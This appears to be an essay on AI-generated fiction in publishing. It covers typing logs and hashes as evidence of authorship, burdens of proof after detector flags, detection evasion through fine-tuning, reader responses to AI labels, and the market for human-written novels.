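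A typing log records each key the author pressed and when, including deletions. The software can replay the session or summarize it in a few figures. Revise, a similar product, lets a writer share a document whose writing history readers can watch like a video. Its maker calls this "proof of typing", as quoted in Feedbagel's *Revise offers writing history replays as proof of human authorship*, which is a more accurate description than most advertising in this field gives.

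A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the string has 64 characters whether the file is a haiku or a trilogy. Changing one comma in the novel gives a completely different string, and in practice nobody can work backwards from the string to the text or write a second text that produces the same one. An author can therefore register a chapter without showing it to anyone:

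1. The software calculates the chapter's hash and sends only the hash to an outside service.
2. The service stores it with the date and time, usually in a form that nobody can alter later without leaving a trace.
3. If a dispute arises, the author produces the chapter, and anyone can calculate its hash again and compare the two.

If the hashes match, the chapter existed in exactly this form by that date, though it may be older. The match doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the chapter, because text from ChatGPT can be hashed just like a novelist's. ObraVera's developer admits that the product can show when someone registered a text and who submitted it, but can't independently confirm whether AI generated it.

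Registration would still have been useful in a case like Ballard's. If she had registered her manuscript before an acquaintance edited it, she could prove which sentences were in it before the edit. That wouldn't prove she wrote them, but it would let others check her claim that the editor introduced the AI-generated text.

Other vendors promise more than this. TypedTrust's *Prove Your Content is Human-Written* shows a sample certificate that lists 14,827 keystrokes over 4 hours and 23 minutes, a hash, and 99.7 percent confidence that a human wrote the document. A writer thinking hard might average that speed, about 56 keystrokes or perhaps 11 words a minute, but so might someone slowly copying from another screen.

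### Typing out a chatbot's text

Max Spero of Pangram told Wired that even a complete typing record can't rule out that the author retyped AI text word for word. A program can also do the typing and add fake pauses. The objection is correct, although Spero sells a competing kind of evidence.

People who copy a finished text tend to type it straight through, while people who are composing pause, go back and revise. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026), which draws on more than 136 million recorded typing events, proposes comparing the timing of the keystrokes with the content of the text. A writer should slow down where the thought is difficult, and a cheat who adds pauses at random will put them in the wrong places. The paper describes the method as resistant to forgery. A determined cheat could still fake the pauses and revisions,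 but doing so for 80,000 words would be tedious enough to deter many people.

The same test could hurt honest authors. If a novelist writes in longhand and then types up the pages, the log will look like copying. Wired also noted that writers move between several documents and record voice notes on their phones, which no single program captures. A log also covers only the wording. One of Bartz's readers pointed out that an author could ask a chatbot for a plot and a chapter-by-chapter outline, then write every sentence unaided and have a perfect record.

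### Friedman's argument and the replies to it

On November 27, while writers and agents were still arguing over the Mertens case, Friedman questioned whether such records prove anything. She writes that some authors do generate a novel from one prompt, as people who don't pay for AI tools often imagine, but others load all their notes and drafts into a project in Claude and revise over many conversations, asking it to close a plot hole in chapter four or find a better ending. These writers have early drafts, character notes and plotting plans, which they use to get better results from the AI, so a heavy AI user would have the same records that are supposed to clear an author. Friedman sees no point in creating a paper trail that a writer wouldn't otherwise keep.

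Two days later, Avis replied in *Articles of Faith* (2026) that an accusation "has stopped being a question of fact" if it rests only on a detector's result and no draft can clear the writer. In August, Avis had argued in *Show Your Receipts* (2026) for keeping records because a finished page contains no evidence of how it was written.

Avis is right that an accusation nobody can answer is unfair, but Friedman can still be right that drafts are weak evidence. The Orélien case provides a better reply to Friedman, because traces of AI in Orélien's early versions counted against him. If finding such traces counts against an author, finding none has to count at least a little in the author's favour. How much depends on how often AI users leave traces, which nobody has measured.

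Some drafts are also better evidence than others. Eleven files that each contain a polished chapter prove very little. A history in which the marked paragraph begins as a clumsy sentence and changes over three weeks, including revisions the writer later abandoned, is much harder to explain away. Friedman's objection is strong against the polished files but weaker against this kind of history.

In Fortune (2026), a memoirist who discloses using AI quotes Friedman as preferring to treat writers as professionals and "judge based on output, not process". The memoirist still keeps detailed records on a personal hard drive, and won a medal from judges who had read the disclosure. Judging by output works well for a prize that allows AI, but a publisher also needs to know whether it can own the copyright in what it buys.

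### What several weak records show together

Writermark is another tool that logs the writing process. Its developer, who signs as Yolm, expects such records to become one of several ways to prove authorship. Several pieces of weak evidence can together make a stronger case.

In the earlier screening example, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 human manuscript in 200 flagged 475 AI-written books and about 48 human ones, so the odds that an LLM wrote a flagged book were 10 to 1. Suppose that the author of one flagged book responds with three kinds of evidence, for which the percentages here are invented:

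| What the author offers | Honest authors who could offer it | Authors of AI-generated books who could | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts with a matching version history | 80 percent | 20 percent | 4 |
| A convincing account of the marked passages | 90 percent | 30 percent | 3 |
| Old messages that quote lines from the book | 50 percent | 10 percent | 5 |

If the three pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 60. Dividing the odds by 60 changes them from 10 to 1 against the author to 6 to 1 in the author's favour. The chance that an LLM wrote the book falls from 91 percent to 14 percent, although no single piece of evidence would have been enough alone.

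The items may well not be independent. Somebody who revised with a chatbot for months would have the version history and know the marked passages well, so the second item might add nothing to the first. Without the second item, the chance is 33 percent. The detector's error rate matters even more. If it wrongly flags only 1 human manuscript in 10,000, the odds start at 500 to 1 against the author, and all three items together only reduce them to about 8 to 1. An agent who trusts Pangram's claimed error rate could reasonably remain unconvinced after looking carefully at good records, but one who doubts that the rate holds for literary novels should give those records much more weight.

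The calculation also shows the danger of expecting authors to have records. On these figures, the odds against an author with no drafts rise from 10:1 to 40:1, even if the drafts were lost with a stolen laptop. Not using logging software also looks more suspicious as more writers adopt it.

### Who should have to prove what

Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild told Wired that asking authors for extra evidence that they are human is an unreasonable burden. The Guild opposes making anyone use the logging tools, and she warned authors not to accuse one another lightly. Friedman doubted that publishers and agents would widely adopt a system that takes money or time, and expected people to forge whatever it required.

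Bartz told Wired she had realised almost at once that *Shy Girl* could start a witch hunt, because anyone can accuse anyone and the damage may be done without firm evidence. In her newsletter she imagines spiteful writers ruining rivals this way, and politicians getting unflattering books cancelled. She has heard of authors getting many bad Goodreads ratings because a book "reads like AI". Her own next novel, *Delete Your Account*, contains chatbot conversations she wrote to imitate an LLM, and she worries about how a detector will classify them. In *What "Human Authored" Means… to Humans* (2026), John Degen of the Writers' Union of Canada complains of a "gotcha" trend in which people secretly run other writers' work through detectors.

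Who should bear the burden of proof depends partly on whether there is a contract. Whoever claims a breach of contract ordinarily has to prove it, so a publisher that accuses an author of breaking the originality warranty should have to show that the author probably did. The Authors Guild says that a publisher that cancels solely because of an accusation or a detector's result would commit a material breach, one serious enough for the author to treat the contract as over. No court has ruled on that claim in these cases, and the wording of the contract would matter.

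McKean would reject a submitted manuscript that felt like AI without trying to prove anything, and nobody is owed an agent. If the book were by an existing client, McKean would reread it and talk to the author, without using software. This distinction seems sensible, because a rejected writer can query another agent, while a writer whose agent publicly withdraws a book may not get anyone to read the next one.

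A flat denial should not settle the matter, though, because authors hold nearly all the evidence about how they worked. A fair process might require the publisher to first identify the passages it doubts and explain why, then give the author a few weeks to respond with whatever records they have. The publisher would count good records in the author's favor but would not treat missing records as a confession. This would let some AI-generated books through, which would harm publishers, but less than losing a career would harm an innocent writer.

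Agents acting alone have little reason to be so patient, because each has to protect their reputation with the same few publishers. Farber, a literary scout, has called on agents to act together. A shared procedure would let an agent ask for time on a client's behalf without seeming to shield a cheat.

It would need to cover private rejections as well. Jane Friedman expects the public scandals to end fairly soon, because the books in the 2026 scandals were acquired before detection tools came into wider use. If publishers check before they buy, fewer authors will lose a deal in public, but more may receive an ordinary rejection without learning that a detector was the reason. McKean mentions a writer who had a chance to answer because they found out that an agent had turned down their full manuscript after running it through Pangram.

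## The debate over whether AI-written books are inevitable

Eleven days after Hachette cancelled *Shy Girl*, McIlroy called the scandal "AI teething pains" and predicted that authors, publishers and readers would come to accept AI's role in most new books. People who say AI-written books are inevitable may mean that AI text is already in published books, that publishers can't keep it out, that readers will accept it, or that AI novels will be good. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the others. For example, readers might reject AI novels even if they are already on sale everywhere, or might enjoy them even if they are badly written.

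### Coral Hart's 371 books

Coral Hart is the pen name of a South African romance writer in her forties who has published 371 books with AI since February 2025, or more than four a week. Before that, she worked in publishing for 14 years and wrote several dozen books without AI, according to an interview with the news agency AFP in The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026). By comparison, the historical romance author Jess Michaels has released 117 novels since 1999, or about four a year, according to The Week.

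Hart chooses the concept and style, describes the characters and outlines each chapter, and her system then generates the text. At first it could write only a paragraph at a time, but now it drafts a whole novel in one run. She finds ChatGPT good at dialogue, Claude good at structure and Grok good at sex scenes. AI edits the draft for story problems and then for continuity errors, such as a character whose eyes change colour. A human proofreader then removes any remaining signs of AI writing and rewrites some passages. Hart may well have invented the stories, but AI generated most of the wording.

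Hart estimates that she has sold more than a million books in all formats and says she earned more than $1 million in the first ten months of 2026. She has a commercial interest in the method, because she has trained several hundred people in it and plans to sell software called Authorythm.

Sales reported earlier were much lower. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a report that Hart released more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in a single year and sold roughly 50,000 copies, an average of at most 250 per book. A million copies of 371 books would average about 2,700 each. Her sales may have grown very quickly, or the larger total may include books she wrote without AI.

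Hart mentions AI only when a sales platform requires it, and Amazon doesn't pass such disclosures on to buyers. Her sales therefore show that people will buy unlabeled AI-generated novels, but not whether a label would deter them.

### AI text in books already on sale

Little doubt remains that published books contain AI text. Detection software finds AI text in more than a third of recent self-published genre novels, and Hart openly describes how she uses AI to write hers. It is much less clear how much AI text the Big Five have published.

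Surveys of authors don't show whether AI-written books are inevitable, because they count every use of AI. Savage's *Is ChatGPT a good writer?* reports that 45 percent of the more than 1,200 authors surveyed by BookBub, a company that sells book promotion, used generative AI for some purpose. Many used it for marketing and administrative tasks, and one who discussed plots and characters with it said they would never let it do the writing. BookBub's customers include many self-published authors, so the figure may not apply to novelists at large publishers.

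The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports on an anonymous survey of 332 people who work in literature. The finding in its title shows how worried novelists are, but they have no special knowledge of what readers will buy.

Some arguments for accepting AI are about help with writing, not machine-written books. Stan argues in *AI is giving writers the support publishing cannot* that AI can offer aspiring novelists editorial input they have long struggled to get. This is plausible, since publishers' editors are overworked and most unpublished writers have no agent. Even if Stan is entirely right, the result could be only more AI-assisted novels that contain no AI text. But editorial help and AI-written text are hard to separate in practice, because a chatbot that finds a weak paragraph will usually offer to rewrite it.

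McIlroy doesn't think publishers can keep limiting how authors use AI. He expects authors to use it more as the technology and their skills improve, while publishers make them swear they used it only for a little research and checking spelling and grammar. Eventually, he thinks, authors will certify responsibility instead of originality: "I am responsible for these words; I claim them as my own."

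Such a promise would be simpler to apply to a case like Ballard's. According to Lincoln Michel in Counter Craft, Ballard wrote in a YouTube comment that the friend who edited the book had changed a lot of the wording and that she had no time for a final check. An author who had certified responsibility could not use that defence. Michel already tells authors that they are responsible for the edits they accept.

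But the promise wouldn't solve the publisher's copyright problem, because an author can take responsibility for text that nobody holds the copyright to. Readers also wouldn't learn from it whether a person wrote the book.

### Whether publishers can keep it out

Kenneth Whyte, who runs Sutherland House and writes its newsletter SHuSH, blames publishers more than the technology. He thinks big houses that buy whatever is already selling find it hard to stop, because a competitor will take any hit they turn down. He therefore calls *Shy Girl* a preview rather than an aberration, though he adds that much of publishing works as it always has.

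If Whyte is right, publishers could exclude many AI-written novels by relying less on sales figures and more on their own reading. A commenter under Michel's post argued more bluntly that AI is inevitable only because "lazy, unethical humans allow it to happen". But reading alone may not be enough. If an LLM did write some of Jerry Falade's crime novel, that did not deter the fourteen publishers who bid for it before his agents withdrew it.

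Software can now do more of the checking. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that, given a simple prompt with no examples, the best general-purpose LLMs identify AI text about as well as specialist detectors. They can also explain their verdicts, which most detectors can't, and name the company whose model wrote a text. They have more trouble recognising text from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A literary agent who already pays for a chatbot could use it to check a manuscript, but would need the author's permission to upload the text.

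A determined writer may still be able to evade detection. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They fine-tuned ChatGPT, training a separate version further on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Pangram caught 97 percent of the passages that LLMs wrote from prompts alone, but only 3 percent of those by the fine-tuned versions. GPTZero, another detector, caught 91 percent of the first group and none of the second. Training a version and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author.

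Pangram has released several new versions since then, so the 3 percent figure may be out of date. Fine-tuning also takes more effort than asking a chatbot for a chapter. An author who worked as Hart does, with ordinary chatbots and one human proofreader, would probably still fail an AI-detection check.

Publishers can refuse books that contain AI text, even if they can't guarantee that they will catch every one. They already reject plagiarised work when they find it, though they can't guarantee that every book is free of plagiarism.

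### What readers accept

Hart replies to critics that "Books are selling" and that readers return rubbish. Chakrabarty and colleagues found some support for this in Amazon's sales. The top-earning author identity in their sample brought in $1.7 million, before Amazon's cut, from eight books with substantial AI text, so not every success depends on releasing hundreds of titles. When they ranked the sampled books in each genre by sales, books with substantial AI text made up 31 percent of new entries to the top 25 by 2026. None of the books disclosed any AI text, so these buyers had not knowingly accepted it.

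In *The ‘Shy Girl’ Fiasco Shows Why Trust in Writers Is Plummeting*, published in the New York Times on March 25, Bartz (2026) says that most readers want to know when an author has used AI. Bartz opposes generative AI in creative writing and fears that readers will start asking every novelist, "Did you actually write this?" Wall, who researches reading culture at the University of Liverpool, thinks the mere suggestion of AI writing disgusts many readers. Wall also worries that distrust leads people to hide their AI use, and wants publishers to label it.

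Neither claim gives a reliable count of readers, since people who post about AI online are likely to feel strongly about it. Ordinary book reviews offer a broader view. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4 percent alleged AI authorship. A third of those allegations concerned books about generative AI, and without that category the rate was about 3 percent. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as an insult for generic writing. On average, reviewers who suspected AI complained more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did.

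The results suggest that most dissatisfied buyers complain about things other than AI, though the books were all non-fiction and readers can't complain about AI text they don't notice. Star ratings also didn't reliably show whether readers suspected AI. The book that drew the most allegations averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

#### Experiments with labels

Researchers can test how disclosure affects readers by giving people the same text with different labels. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes the largest set of these experiments, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans. Across 16 experiments with 27,000 people, telling readers that AI had helped write a sample lowered their evaluations by an average of 6.2 percent. Describing the work as a human-AI collaboration did not reliably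 reduce the drop. Authors who used only a little AI therefore have a reason not to mention it, which supports McIlroy's warning about concealment.

These experiments ended in June 2024, so they can't show whether readers have become more tolerant since. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) reports a smaller test, which used a story of about 200 words by Claude. Some of the 254 participants were told that an American writer had written it, others were told that Claude had, and the rest were given no author. The average ratings were 4.72 out of 7 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none.

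Todasco and Cesare found no reliable penalty for the AI label, but their test had too few people to rule one out. The drop from 4.72 to 4.52, about 4 percent, could have happened by chance, but it is not far from the 6.2 percent in the larger experiments.

The label did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. They typically estimated 148 minutes for the human author and 6 minutes for Claude, and people who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more. Participants who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had the AI label, while those who liked AI showed little or no difference. The average penalty can therefore be small even when some readers mind a great deal.

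Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed 556 people passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 ways, alongside GPT-4's versions of the same exercises. Participants chose the passage that better matched a given style. They picked the AI version 55.3 percent of the time with no labels, 47.8 percent with correct labels and 61.5 percent with the labels swapped.

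The passages didn't change, so the labels caused the difference of 13.7 percentage points between the last two results. However, the human label named Queneau, and some participants may have been deferring to a famous author more than rejecting AI. Haverals and Martin used neutral labels only when they repeated the test on AI models, which were even more biased in favour of human authorship than people were.

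Hart asks people who turned against Orélien's novel, "do you hate it, or do you hate AI?" The experiments suggest that people are reacting partly to the AI label. This doesn't make the reaction unreasonable, because many readers care who wrote a book as well as how it reads. Even Richard Susskind, an advocate of AI, is quoted in The Spectator Australia as saying that an essential part of reading literature is knowing that "another human is at the other end".

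No one in these tests had to spend money or several evenings on a novel. The penalty for an AI label could be much larger in a bookshop if some readers refuse to buy AI novels at all, or smaller if buyers overlook the label. Todasco and Cesare found that 14 percent of their original 300 participants couldn't correctly recall the supposed author minutes after reading the name.

### How good the writing is

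Michel admits that AI's supporters have a point about *Shy Girl*, since people bought and enjoyed a book that he thinks an LLM probably wrote. But he concludes only that AI prose has reached the level of bad human prose, and he doubts that it can compete with good authors.

In the 2025 fine-tuning experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues tested AI against 28 writers, nearly all from leading graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers and three LLMs each produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The same writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

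In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers tended to prefer the AI passage, and a ratio below 1 the human one.

| Readers and question | AI with prompts only | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers, writing quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Expert readers, likeness to the author | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers, writing quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| General readers, likeness to the author | 1.06 | 16.65 |

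These ratios make the preferences look larger than they were. If *p* is the probability that a reader chooses the AI passage, each ratio divides the odds of choosing that passage, *p* / (1 − *p*), by the odds of choosing the human one, (1 − *p*) / *p*, which gives the square of *p* / (1 − *p*). Experts judging the quality of fine-tuned AI preferred the AI passage somewhat more than half the time (*p* = 0.58), but the ratio was about 1.9. For general readers, *p* was 0.70.

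The general readers also hardly agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement on the prompted passages was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Their overall result therefore averages very different tastes and is a poor guide to what any one of them will like.

The experiment is strong evidence that AI can produce short passages that trained writers admire, but weaker evidence about novels. The task was imitation, which suits a model trained on everything an author has published, while a novelist normally has to find a style and something to say. A 450-word passage is also too short to test whether AI can sustain a coherent plot. *StoryScope* could distinguish 5,000-word AI stories from human ones by their narrative choices. But the imitation experiment used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which much stronger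 models have since replaced. Experts might no longer prefer human writing so strongly over the writing AI produces from prompts alone.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed 21 of the expert writers after telling them which passages AI had written. Many lost confidence in their judgement and said they could no longer reliably tell good AI writing from human writing. Some began to value writing more for the process and intention behind it and less for the quality of the result. If that view spreads, AI could match human prose without ending the demand for human authors.

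The wording of bestsellers offers some support for Michel's comparison. In their study of Amazon sales, Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of five or more words that appeared in a handful of earlier books but nowhere in a huge sample of the internet. One example from an AI book was "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Such phrases made up 45.0 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, 37.7 percent in the 50 top-earning books with none, and 19.1 percent in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary awards.

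By this measure of how familiar the phrasing is, popular human-written self-published novels were much closer to AI-written books than to prize-winning novels. A book full of familiar phrases can still tell a good story, but the similarity helps explain why AI might compete with genre bestsellers before it competes with literary fiction.

### Who will pay for human-written novels

Michel expects some readers to refuse AI in the art they consume, some not to care, and a fairly large group to seek it out. He suspects that the people who like AI fiction most will pay for access to better models and prompt their own stories rather than buy books that someone else prompted. One of his commenters similarly objected to paying for something anyone could generate with $29 and a few words.

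People were already using AI to generate a lot of fiction for themselves. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations and found that over a third involved fiction, including role play, fan fiction and erotica. Heavy users produced much of it. One revised the same time-travel romance about a news editor called Meredith Lexington in more than 30 conversations. In another case, a fan fiction writer who posted a chapter every two weeks discovered that a devoted reader was pasting each one into ChatGPT to get a version of the next while waiting.

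The conversations came from volunteers who used a research website, so the share among all ChatGPT users is probably not a third. But these readers wanted familiar stories quickly and with small variations, which is roughly what Hart sells. Readers who can generate such stories themselves have little need to buy one of Hart's 371 books, so wider acceptance of AI fiction might hurt AI publishers as well as human authors.

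Michel advises publishers to focus on readers who want human work, because machine-made books will always be cheaper elsewhere. The sales data suggest that the market for human work is still large. Books with no detected AI text made up 63 percent of the titles that Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled but 73 percent of the top 5 percent by early sales. Buyers had no AI labels to go by, so they probably preferred these books for other reasons, such as quality or an author's existing following.

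A preference for human-written books may not be enough to support the people who write them. In seven of the eight genre groups, books without AI text released in 2025 earned less early revenue on average than those released in 2023. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which the number of books grows faster than the money readers spend on them. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the group with the least AI text, where revenue per human-written book rose by 35 percent. That pattern fits dilution, but growing enthusiasm for fantasy or horror could also have produced it.

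Some publishers have started to use human authorship as a selling point. In 2025 Faber put "Human-written" stickers on *Helm*, a novel that took Sarah Hall decades to write, according to The Spectator Australia. The label experiments suggest that such stickers could make readers value a book slightly more. Hall's long effort may also help, since people enjoyed a story more when they thought it had taken longer to write. The stickers work only if readers believe them, and one false sticker could make readers doubt the rest.
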